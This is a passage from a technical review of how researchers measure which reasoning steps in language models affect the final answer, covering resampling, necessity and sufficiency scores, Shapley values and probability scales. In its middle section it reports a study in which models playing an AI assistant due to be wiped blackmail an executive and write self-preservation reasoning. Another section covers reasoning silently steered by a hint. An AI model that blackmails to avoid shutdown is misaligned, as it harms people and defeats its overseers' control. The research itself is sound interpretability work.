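The third step of the procedure leaves out new sentences that mean the same as the original. Suppose 70 of the 100 new sentences are versions of the original, such as "12+12+12=36", and the model answers 30 with probability 0.90 after each of them, as it does after the original. After the other 30 sentences, the probability is only 0.40. The average over all 100 is 0.75, so the original sentence appears to add 0.15 to the probability. Compared only with the sentences that differ from it, the original adds 0.50.

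To apply the filter, Bogdan and colleagues used a small model to turn each original sentence and its replacement into lists of numbers representing their meanings. They compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A replacement counted as different if the similarity was below 0.8, the median over all their pairs, so about half of all replacements passed. The share varied by type of sentence. Resampling a plan or an expression of uncertainty often produced something different, whereas a resampled calculation was more likely to be the same as the original.

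In an appendix, they write that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of sentences that keep coming back in similar form. The pens example suggests that it underestimates their importance. If replacements with the same meaning lead to the same answers as the original, including them can only bring the two answer distributions closer together, whether the score uses KL divergence or a simple difference. The filter is still useful because it corrects this underestimate.

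Similarity of this kind also measures meaning only roughly. "3×12=36" and "3×12=38" differ in one character, so the filter would probably treat them as the same sentence and discard the most informative replacement. The authors acknowledge that the score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter. This is most likely to happen with calculations.

### Plans and calculations

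Bogdan and colleagues applied the procedure to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition math problems, and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. They analyzed each trace only up to the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. A third were calculations, a fifth recalled facts, and plans and expressions of uncertainty made up about 15% each.

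They also scored every sentence by forcing the model to answer 100 times just before it and 100 times just after it, then comparing the two distributions of answers. Calculations had the largest effect by this measure. With resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. They found the same difference on the same questions with a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

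One problem, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows how the two measures differ. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first calculates 5×4=20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and a leading zero doesn't count. The share of rollouts reaching 19 falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model's reasoning moves toward 20. The share jumps at sentence 13, a proposal to work out the number's value in decimal instead. No other sentence in the trace has a higher score.

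Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 does not reveal this jump, because the only answer written so far is 20 and the model does not reach 19 until sentence 41. The plan contains no number that could help the model answer immediately, but the later calculations do, so the forced answer changes when they appear. By then the plan has largely determined those calculations, and if a researcher resamples one, the model usually writes much the same calculation again.

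One of the published alternatives to sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal first, and its rollout ends in the right answer. It restates sentence 13's plan in different words, so the filter should remove it. Another alternative states that 6 in binary is 0110, which is the fact the model needs, but its rollout still ends in a wrong answer.

It is too early to conclude that plans generally matter more than calculations. Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts at each step for small Qwen3 models. They called a step consequential if they were 95% confident that it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. In correct solutions from Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning mode on, the steps most often consequential were calculations and expressions of uncertainty. With it off, they were expressions of uncertainty and self-checks.

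Du and colleagues used no filter for meaning. That should have lowered the scores of predictable steps such as calculations, but calculations still came near the top. The studies differ in so many other ways, including model size and how they split the traces, that we can't tell which difference reversed the ranking. Expressions of uncertainty score high in both, so that finding seems fairly safe.

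Similar sentences can also differ greatly in their effect, which averages over categories don't show. In one geometry solution from the study, the model twice writes that it may have made an error. The first such sentence, about the problem setup, has no effect on the probability of the model's final answer. The second, about the coordinates of one point, leads to a sign error and raises that probability from about 52% to 94%.

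### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence may not remove its idea. If we replace "3×12=36" at the start, the model may still write "that makes 36 pens" two lines later, which makes the original line seem unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore measured how hard an idea is to remove. They resampled from the sentence, searched the new continuation for the sentence closest to it in meaning, and, if the match was close enough, resampled again from there. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

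They combined this with a stricter measure of importance, counterfactual++, which uses the same KL divergence as before but includes only rollouts in which nothing resembling the original sentence appears anywhere in the rest of the trace.

Macar and colleagues' main test was a scenario that researchers at Anthropic devised. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm, and reads the company's email. It learns that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at five o'clock, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The team collected 80 traces that led to blackmail, 20 from each of four open reasoning models, and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model placed each response in one of six classes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

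Many of the traces contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These were the least resilient kind of sentence in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, even though a reader would naturally take them as the reason for the blackmail. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail scored higher. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had given all the categories rather similar scores, so requiring that the idea not reappear revealed differences that measure had largely missed.

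The high score for plans may overstate their influence, because the stricter measure selects rollouts by what happens later in them. For example, rollouts that never contain anything like "The plan is to send an email to Kyle threatening to expose his affair" are, almost by definition, rollouts in which the model doesn't blackmail Kyle. Their answers would differ from the original even if that sentence had no effect and the decision had come from elsewhere. This kind of selection should, if anything, inflate the scores of the self-preservation sentences too, but those stayed close to zero. I think that makes their low scores more convincing than the high score for plans.

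Even so, the experiment tests only the effect of sentences in the model's reasoning. The emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt in every rollout, so the result shows that stating a wish to survive adds little, but not how much the threat itself contributes. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether current models act to preserve themselves.

### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

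To compare on-policy and off-policy text directly, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. For the off-policy version, they wrote sentences by hand or took them from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in different contexts. For the on-policy version, they sampled candidates from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. They used the blackmail scenario, a similar one about whistleblowing, and problems from MATH.

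In the two scenarios, the handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed how often the model blackmailed or blew the whistle. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The researchers also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. In the table, "ignored" means the model carried on as if the sentence were not there, and "new plan" means it changed its approach. In the remaining cases, it responded to the sentence but kept the same approach.

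| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
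| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In both scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences least often. For blackmail, the rate of new plans was only slightly higher with resampled sentences (67.4%) than with handwritten ones (64.7%), so most of the gap in final behaviour must have arisen later in the trace. The order reverses in mathematics, where the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Most of the editing experiments described so far used mathematics or other questions with one right answer, so the case against handwritten edits is weakest where researchers have used them most. But the table has no figures for planted arithmetic errors, which are a different kind of edit from vague expressions of doubt.

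Resampled sentences may also have larger effects because they are more specific than the handwritten ones, or even about something different, although both were chosen to share a meaning. In one example, the model has just speculated that Kyle's lover could have his passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." A handwritten counterpart is "Actually, I'm not sure about this." Both express doubt, but the resampled sentence rejects a particular idea, while the handwritten one could refer to anything. In the consequences category, one handwritten question is about the potential consequences of an action, while a resampled one is about whether an email requires any action. The comparison shows that sentences fitted to their context have more influence, but it doesn't separate the effect of the fit from that of the extra content.

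### Traces written under the influence of a hint

Resampling can also show how a hint influences the answer when the trace never mentions it, as with the user's "I think it's 28" in the earlier pens example. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each, they picked a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.

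They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 rollouts, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Any remaining influence of the hint had to come through the copied text. The share of rollouts choosing the hinted answer generally rose little by little as they copied more of the trace, and no single sentence was responsible. The hint also affected what the model left out, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

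The authors call this nudged reasoning. They argue that the hint biases many small decisions about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, rather than leading the model to fix on an answer and invent a justification. The gradual rise fits that account but doesn't rule out an invented justification, which would also make a stronger case for B as the model read more of it. It would help to check whether copying traces in which the model chose B without a hint raises the share in the same way. Under either account, a person or program looking for one false sentence in such a trace may not find one.

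### Cost and the need for varied answers

The traces in *Thought Anchors* average about 4,200 tokens, so a rollout from a typical point generates around 2,100 more. Running 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences therefore takes roughly 30 million tokens for a single trace. Wei and colleagues object to resampling partly because it takes so much computation, and Du and colleagues had to leave out the longest 19% of the reasoning model's traces for the same reason. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

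They also tried a design that needed less compute, in which they sampled many traces and resampled each sentence only once. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate, 500 times for each version of the prompt. The researchers grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the probability of "yes" within each group. Sentences noting that the decision was only about an interview raised that probability by up to 7.5 percentage points, presumably because the bar for an interview is lower than for a job. "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, even though 99% of the traces containing it ended in "no", because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Since this design averages over similar sentences, it doesn't show what one sentence did in one trace.

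Even with unlimited computing, resampling can detect a step's influence only when the model's answers vary. If every rollout ends in the same answer, no sentence can score above zero. The ten MATH problems were ones the model solved about half the time, the résumé prompts were the eight on which its decisions varied, and the 40 MMLU questions were ones where the hint worked. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found fewer traces with consequential steps on easier problem sets. They also found that rollouts favoured the correct answer from the first step to the last in 61% of the traces from Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, compared with 24% when the mode was off. They infer that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

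That inference goes too far, because each rollout includes all the reasoning the model writes after the cut. Suppose a model can solve the pens problem only by writing out the calculation, and always writes it. Every rollout then ends in 30 wherever the researcher cuts the trace, so resampling gives the line "3×12=36" a score of zero. Changing 36 to 38 could still change most of the answers to 32. Resampling measures how much the answer depends on the model writing this sentence rather than another it might have written. A researcher still has to insert a wrong number to find out whether the answer depends on one the model always gets right.

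## How is a step credited when other steps carry the same information?

Inserting a wrong number can also fail to reveal an influence when the right number appears elsewhere in the trace. Suppose the model checks its work on the pens problem before it answers:

1. "3×12=36"
2. "36−6=30"
3. "Check: 12+12+12=36, and 36−6=30"

A researcher changes the second line to "36−6=32", keeps the other two and forces an answer. The model still answers 30, because the check contains that number. The researcher then restores the second line and changes the check to end in 32. The model answers 30 again, this time from the second line. Based on these two edits, neither line seems to affect the answer. But when the researcher changes both at once, the model answers 32, so at least one of them must have supplied the original answer.

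### Needed together, or each enough

Zhao and colleagues distinguish an "and" case from an "or" case, using a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. The task is to find the distance between the centres of its inscribed and circumscribed circles. In the "and" trace, one step works out the two radii, r = 4 and R = 65/8, and another puts them into Euler's formula, distance² = R(R − 2r), which gives √65/8. The answer needs both steps, so altering either one changes it. In the "or" trace, one step uses Euler's formula and another finds the same distance from coordinates. Either step is enough to give the answer, so altering only one leaves it unchanged.

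Necessity and sufficiency distinguish the "and" case from the "or" case. Necessity is how much the probability of the reference answer falls when a researcher alters the step and leaves the other steps intact. Sufficiency is how much an intact step raises that probability when the steps before it are wrong. A step in the "and" case has high necessity and low sufficiency, because it cannot rescue the answer by itself. In the "or" case, necessity is low and sufficiency is high. The 2023 experiments with planted mistakes measured only necessity, since the researchers altered one sentence and kept everything before it. Tests of this kind cannot distinguish a check that can correct earlier errors from one that cannot.

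### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues measure both quantities and average them. They call the steps before the one they are scoring its context, and they force an answer immediately after the step, so later steps play no part. This gives four versions of the text and four probabilities of the reference answer:

necessity = P(context intact, step intact) − P(context intact, step altered)

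sufficiency = P(context altered, step intact) − P(context altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The vertical bars mean that the sign is dropped. To alter a step or its context, the researchers add a random offset of up to 3 in either direction to the numbers in it. Here are invented probabilities of the answer 30 for the check in the pens trace:

| | Check intact | Check altered | Effect of the check |
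|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 and 2 intact | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Lines 1 and 2 altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305. On necessity alone, the check would have scored 0.01, about as low as a filler line.

Although the score runs from 0 to 1, a perfect "and" step reaches only 0.5, because its necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 0. A perfect "or" step also scores 0.5. A step can score above 0.7 only if its necessity and sufficiency are both above 0.4, so it must affect the answer whatever the earlier steps contain. A late line that states the final result is a likely candidate if the model copies the result from it.

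### How the scores are distributed

Most steps score close to zero. Zhao and colleagues scored the traces of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. The average score was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Their abstract gives 2.3% as the share of steps that drive the model's prediction, but a cutoff of 0.7 excludes every pure "and" step and every pure "or" step, the two kinds the score was built to find. The 6.4% figure is fairer, though still small.

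The revised version of the study reports how many steps score 0.005 or less in much larger and newer models. Nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps score this low, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super's. These shares depend on the cutoff. They also don't follow model size in any obvious way, since Kimi-K2.6, by far the largest of the three with a trillion parameters, has the middle share.

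The same step often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, or the reverse, which supports measuring both. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues call any above-average effect "high", and the average effect is tiny. High-scoring and low-scoring steps also alternate within a trace, which they take as evidence against classing whole traces as either real computation or after-the-fact justification.

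They found much the same distribution on AIME as on easier problems, and concluded that difficulty does not necessarily make reasoning more faithful. Du and colleagues counted the traces that contain a consequential step, and found fewer of them when the problems are easier. These findings can both hold, because a long response to a hard problem has many more chances to include one influential step, even if the share of such steps stays the same.

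### Checks that change nothing

The sufficiency test is most useful for self-verification, where a model writes something like "Wait, let me recompute". A check that confirms an earlier result should have low necessity even if the model uses it, so only its sufficiency can show whether it had any effect. In a summary of the first version of their study, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that around 12% of self-verification steps in the Qwen model and 21% in a small Nemotron model scored below 0.005, meaning that the model's probability for its answer barely changed in either test.

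In one example, a model must find the side of an octagon cut from a 10-inch square. It gets 10√2 − 10, or 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute 10√2−10 more accurately", works through the decimals and arrives at 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scores below 0.005. When the researchers change a 1 to a 4 and garble several exponents in Nemotron3-Nano's check of a trigonometric identity, the probability of the model's answer changes by less than one part in a hundred billion.

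Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. They report that altering the steps before a decorative check could always turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even though the intact check may contain more than enough information to recover the correct answer. This is better evidence than low necessity alone, because it shows the model failing to use a correct calculation when it needed one. It doesn't show that the check would be useless in an ordinary trace, where the model keeps writing and might work out whether the check or the earlier steps are right. The test forces an answer before the model can do this.

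We can't tell from these percentages whether models are especially prone to empty checks without knowing how many of their other steps score below 0.005. Most steps score low, so 12% may well be no higher than the rate for ordinary calculations.

### Removing the low-scoring steps

If low-scoring steps do nothing, a model should manage without them, and the pruning results mentioned at the start broadly support this. The 66% that the abstract reports as a reduction is probably the share of tokens that remained, because the pruned traces averaged 488 tokens, or 66.7% of the original 732.

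Cutting a third without losing accuracy is still a good result. But the score is not an ideal guide to pruning, because a redundant step can score well. The check in the pens trace scores 0.305, yet removing it would do almost no harm as long as the second line stays. Pruning by this score would therefore tend to keep both. Pruning by necessity alone would instead mark both lines as removable, and removing both would leave the model without the result. The damage from removing high-scoring steps also depends on which ones are removed together, which scores for single steps don't show.

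### Lost signs and missing numbers

Zhao and colleagues deliberately drop the signs because they want to know how much the model uses a step, regardless of whether the step helps or harms. As a result, the scores don't distinguish mistakes from sound steps, a distinction that a developer looking for the cause of an error would want. Suppose the model first writes "3×12=35", later corrects itself and answers 30. Right after the mistake, the probability of 30 is low, and an offset that happens to turn 35 into 36 raises it. The mistake can therefore score as high as a correct line that leads to 30.

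Absolute values also hide disagreement between the two tests. A step with a necessity of 0.30 and a sufficiency of −0.30 scores 0.30, and so does a step that raises the probability by 0.30 in both tests. Random variation can only raise the score of a step with no real effect. If its two measured effects are 0.02 and −0.02 because of the particular offsets, it scores 0.02 instead of zero.

Du and colleagues' advantage measure can be positive or negative, and they can apply it to the probability of either the model's answer or the correct answer. In a trace that ends in a mistake, a sound objection to that mistake would typically have a negative advantage for the model's answer and a positive one for the correct answer. However, the advantage handles redundancy no better than other single comparisons do. Du and colleagues write that a low value can mean either that the outcome was already settled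 or that the step said nothing useful.

Numerical offsets also can't be applied to steps written in words. Zhao and colleagues delete a line such as "Add up the boxes, then take away the broken pens" because it has no number to change. Its score then reflects the effect of removing a line, whereas the score for "36−6=30" reflects the effect of inserting a wrong number that the model may copy. Inserted errors can affect the score whenever a step is compared only with an altered version. A calculation could therefore score higher than a plan simply because the two were altered differently.

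When the researchers alter the context, they change only its numbers and leave the words as they were. Suppose the model states the plan above and repeats it three lines later. To test whether the repetition is enough by itself, the first statement would have to be removed or changed. But it contains no numbers, so it stays in the "altered" context, and the repetition appears to add nothing. The sufficiency test was meant to detect this kind of redundancy, but it mostly can't for steps in words. For commonsense questions, the researchers instead had another model, GPT-5, rewrite the reasoning. In a question about where to find magazines, for example, it changed "bookstores" to "train stations". The scores were again mostly low, with a few high ones.

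### When sufficiency counts against a step

Not everyone regards sufficiency as a sign that the model uses a step. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, remove one sentence at a time to measure necessity and show the model one sentence by itself to measure sufficiency. Their score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

so a sentence that gives the answer unaided loses credit. They reason that in a genuine chain of reasoning every link matters and no single link is enough. Putting the check's values from the pens example into this formula gives 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, compared with a True-Thinking Score of 0.305. (The two studies measure sufficiency differently, so this only illustrates the direction of the disagreement.) The formula suits the "and" case and gives almost nothing in the "or" case. It also penalises any trace that ends by stating its result, because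 that sentence is nearly always enough.

Basu and Chakraborty applied their score to 16 models through the companies' ordinary interfaces, without access to probabilities. On school word problems, Kimi-K2.5 got 2% right when told to answer directly and 96% with a trace, but removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. They call this scaffolding, meaning that the trace helps but its particular steps are interchangeable. Redundancy between steps could explain this result, but it seems more likely that the model worked out the missing steps itself during the test. A single sentence was also enough 90.9% of the time, and most single sentences from a worked solution do not contain the answer. If the model did fill in the rest, the low necessity is weak evidence of how it used the original trace.

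The study presents OpenAI's o4-mini as the best example of genuine reasoning. When the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, removing one sentence of its reasoning changed its answer 88.3% of the time (necessity), and one sentence alone recovered the answer only 1.6% of the time (sufficiency). With two possible answers, guessing would recover the original about half the time, so a rate of 1.6% means the model almost always gave either the opposite verdict or no readable verdict. A model that returned nothing usable after every edit would get a perfect score, with 100% necessity and zero sufficiency. Until this explanation is ruled out, the o4-mini result on this task is weak evidence of genuine reasoning.

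### Sharing credit with Shapley values

Another approach is to divide the credit among the steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. An experimenter alters every step of the trace, then restores the steps one at a time in a random order, noting how much each restoration raises the probability of the reference answer. A step's Shapley value is the average rise it produces over all possible orders, and the values of all the steps add up to the total rise from restoring every step.

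The four probabilities in the worked example are enough to calculate the check's Shapley value if lines 1 and 2 count as a single player. Restoring the check first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.70, a gain of 0.60. Restoring it second raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.95, a gain of 0.01. The average gain is 0.305, which equals the True-Thinking Score. For lines 1 and 2, the gains are 0.84 and 0.25, which average 0.545. The two averages add up to 0.85, the full increase from 0.10 to 0.95. So when both of a step's effects are positive, its True-Thinking Score is its Shapley value in a game with two players, the step and its whole context.

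Treating the context as one player changes the credit once there are more than two steps. The table below uses a three-step trace in which the probability of the answer is either 0 or 1. In the "or" column, any one intact step is enough for the answer, and in the "and" column, all three are needed. Each cell lists the credit for the first, second and third step.

| Method | Any one step is enough | All three are needed |
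|---|---|---|
| Alter one step, keep the others | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Add steps in written order, forcing an answer each time | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| True-Thinking Score | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Shapley value | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

The True-Thinking Score is 0.5 for each later copy, however many copies there are, so it shows that a step could be enough to produce the answer but not what share of the credit it should get. When all three steps are needed, the first two score zero because the researcher forces an answer before the third step exists. The effect is weaker in real models, which can do some of the remaining work without writing it down. Still, it probably helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found higher scores, on average, toward the end of a trace. The steps have equal Shapley values in both columns, so these values don't distinguish steps that repeat each other from steps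 that are all needed.

The True-Thinking Score can also miss a step's influence entirely. Suppose a number appears three times and the model uses the majority value. If the first two copies are intact, altering the third doesn't change the answer. If the researcher changes the first two to the same wrong number, restoring the third doesn't change the answer either. The third copy therefore scores zero, but its Shapley value is ⅓ because it determines the majority whenever exactly one of the other copies is intact. Some of the self-checks with near-zero scores could be cases like this, where several altered lines outweigh a correct check.

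Gao (2023) had this sort of voting in mind when estimating Shapley values for the numbers in a trace. The study replaced numbers with underscores and measured how the probabilities of later numbers changed. In one example trace, credit was more spread out in GPT-4 than in two older models, as we would expect if stronger models draw on several sources for the same number. But one example can't establish a trend. Gao also set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, so a number that made the model's next result less likely appears to have had no effect.

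The Shapley calculation keeps every line in its place and varies only the order in which the researcher restores the lines. One reader objected that Shapley values assume players can join in any order, while the order of words in a text matters. The objection is mistaken if it means that the calculation rearranges the text, but it does point to a real difficulty. Shapley values count combinations in which "36−6=30" is intact and "3×12=36" is blank, even though the model wrote the second line after reading the first. A researcher who wants credit to follow the order of writing could restore the lines only in that order. This gives the second row of the table, where the first copy gets all the credit and any repetition gets none. Neither division is wrong, because Shapley values show which text the model can draw on at the end, while the fixed order shows where the result first appeared.

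The amount of computation is a more practical obstacle. A trace of 20 steps has over a million combinations of intact and altered steps, whereas the True-Thinking Score needs four forced answers per step, or 80 in all. *SalaMAnder* (2025) reduces the number of units by treating each mathematical expression as one, then estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Randomness in the answers is another obstacle, which *llmSHAP* (2025) describes for Shapley values of parts of a prompt. If the researcher samples a new answer each time a combination comes up, the shares may not add up to the total. Reusing the first result for each combination restores the sum. Sampling each combination many times makes the shares more stable but does not guarantee the sum. Reading the answer's probability directly from the model should avoid the problem, since the same text then always gives the same value.

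*SkillShapley* (2026) provides direct evidence that Shapley values rank steps better than removing one step at a time, though it ranks steps in written instructions for AI agents rather than in a model's reasoning. When the researchers deleted steps from the top of each ranking, performance fell fastest with exact Shapley values on all three tasks where they could calculate them. The comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because calculating them involves testing the steps in every combination. Instructions that a person wrote in advance may also overlap much less than the lines of a model's own reasoning.

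### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine the two ideas in a single probability, which they take from Pearl. For one step, they compare the original trace with a version in which a wrong or different step takes its place and the model rewrites everything after it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is

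PNS = P(right answer with the original trace, and wrong answer with the changed one)

The two success rates alone do not determine how often the model would be right with the original step but wrong with the replacement, because that depends on how both versions of the same run turn out. Suppose the model is right in 90% of runs with the original step and in 60% with the replacement. The share of runs in which only the original succeeds is then at least 30%, and it could be as high as 40% if the original would have succeeded in every run where the replacement fails.

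Yu and colleagues need two assumptions to get an exact value. Exogeneity means that each step depends only on the question and the earlier steps, with no outside influence, which is reasonable for a language model. Monotonicity means that replacing a step with an incorrect one never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Every run that succeeds with the replacement would then have succeeded with the original as well, and subtracting those runs leaves

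PNS = P(right answer with the original trace) − P(right answer with the changed trace)

or 0.30 in the example. Monotonicity is hard to believe of a model that makes random mistakes. Rewriting the rest of a trace gives it a fresh chance to avoid an error, and a strange step may prompt it to start again.

They therefore offer an alternative to monotonicity, which is to assume that the original trace always gives the right answer. The first probability is then 1, and the formula becomes

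PNS = 1 − P(right answer with the changed trace)

In practice, the score is 1 minus the average rating of several sampled rewrites of the trace, computed after checking once whether the original trace leads to the right answer. Another model rates the rewrites on whether the reasoning is coherent and whether the answer is right.

This estimate lacks a control in which the original step stays and the model rewrites only what follows. Suppose a step has no effect on the answer, in a problem the model solves one time in five. About four in five of the rewritten traces will fail whatever replaces the step, so the step will appear to have a PNS of 0.80. The pruning results fit this concern. When Qwen-2.5-72B supplied the replacements from its own continuations, the method shortened solutions to school word problems from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0. On AIME problems, where only 16.7% of the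 original answers were right, it shortened them from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Hard problems may need nearly every step, but a model that rarely recovers the answer would produce the same numbers.

Zhao and colleagues object that the method tests sufficiency only for the whole trace. For a single step, it keeps the earlier steps unchanged and so measures necessity, as the older tests did. The check in the pens trace would again score close to zero. This matters less for pruning, because Yu and colleagues remove steps iteratively until every remaining step passes the test. Once one of two duplicate steps is removed, the other can become necessary and be kept. Yu and colleagues also require the rewritten steps to differ in meaning from the originals, which makes it harder for a rewrite to restate a deleted idea.

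Accuracy rose after pruning in most comparisons, for example from 90.0% to 97.0% on the school word problems. The published algorithm prunes only traces that already lead to the right answer, so removing steps alone cannot explain the increase. Some wrong traces must also have been repaired or scored differently.

A fairer test of the pruned traces is whether other models learn from them. Yu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on 1,229 pruned traces and, separately, on the unpruned versions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model trained on pruned traces used 912 tokens on average and got 78.2% right, while the one trained on unpruned traces used 1,457 tokens and got 81.6% right. The original model got 76.4% right. Keeping the steps that the method had judged unnecessary therefore made the trained model's output about 60% longer, but also slightly more accurate.

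## Should the change in confidence be measured in absolute or relative terms?

Most of the scores described so far measure an absolute shift by subtracting one probability from another. By this measure, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is ten times as large as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. A relative shift divides the change by the starting probability, which makes the fall from 0.02 larger because it halves the probability. The choice of measure can therefore change which step appears to matter most.

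### Five scales

Suppose the reference answer has probability p when a step is intact and q after an edit. Researchers commonly express the change in one of these ways:

absolute shift = p − q

relative shift = (p − q) ÷ p

log ratio = log(p ÷ q)

log-odds shift = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) − log(q ÷ (1 − q))

margin shift = logit margin with the step intact − logit margin after the edit

The logit margin is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. It can't be calculated from p and q alone, so it is not in the table below, which uses invented numbers and natural logarithms.

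| Change in probability | Absolute shift | Relative shift | Log ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 0.100 | 11.1% | 0.118 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.010 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 to 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.61 |

Which fall in confidence counts as the largest depends on the scale. Among the following three, the fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is largest in absolute terms, the fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is largest in relative terms, and the fall from 0.999 to 0.995 is largest in log-odds.

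The log ratio ranks changes in the same order as the relative shift, but has the advantage that successive changes add up. If one step raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.40 and the next raises it from 0.40 to 0.80, each increases it by 100%, but together they increase it by 300%. The log ratio is 0.69 in size for each step and 1.39 for both together.

The log-odds shift also includes the relative change in the chance of any other answer. When the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.995, the chance of a different answer rises from 0.001 to 0.005. This fivefold increase contributes log 5, which is nearly all of the 1.61 shift.

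With two possible answers, the logit margin equals the log-odds. With more answers, they differ because the margin includes only the strongest rival. In the first pens example, with logits of 9, 6 and 4, the margin for 30 is 3, while its log-odds are 2.87. Some writers also call the log-odds "the logit". *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) does this when comparing parts of images that a network recognised with probabilities very close to 1. It warns that this "logit" is not the raw score that deep learning researchers mean by the word.

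### Confidence close to 0 or 1

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its True-Thinking Score is 0.005 or less. A step that moves the probability between 0.999 and 0.995 in both the necessity and the sufficiency test scores 0.004, so it counts as decorative. Yet it shifts the log-odds twice as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 does. A fall from 0.50 to 0.495 shifts the log-odds by only 0.02.

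A step therefore needs a much stronger effect to reach a fixed threshold when the model is already nearly certain. Some of the steps that Zhao and colleagues count as decorative may have missed the threshold for this reason, especially on problems that are easy for their models, but we can't tell how many from the scores alone. Their sufficiency test reduces this problem somewhat, because altering the earlier steps usually lowers the model's confidence. But the probability may fall close to 0, where absolute shifts are also small.

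This problem arose earlier in activation patching, which replaces a model's internal values at chosen positions with values from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a case where a probability was too low to fall much further. GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. One component of the model was known to work against the right answer. In the altered sentences, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. This component's measured effect was −0.022, which didn't pass their test for an unusual component. Measuring the logit difference between the two names did reveal the component.

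The same could happen to a misleading step. If a model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.03 before the step, even a strong argument against that answer can lower the probability by at most 0.03.

Zhang and Nanda also found that the scale can reverse a ranking. They disrupted the name in prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with random noise, then restored the model's internal values at different tokens. The effects at the last token of the name were 1.74 times those at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 0.77 times when measured in logit difference. A researcher looking for where the model retrieves the fact would have picked a different place depending on the scale.

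### The case for logits, and its limits

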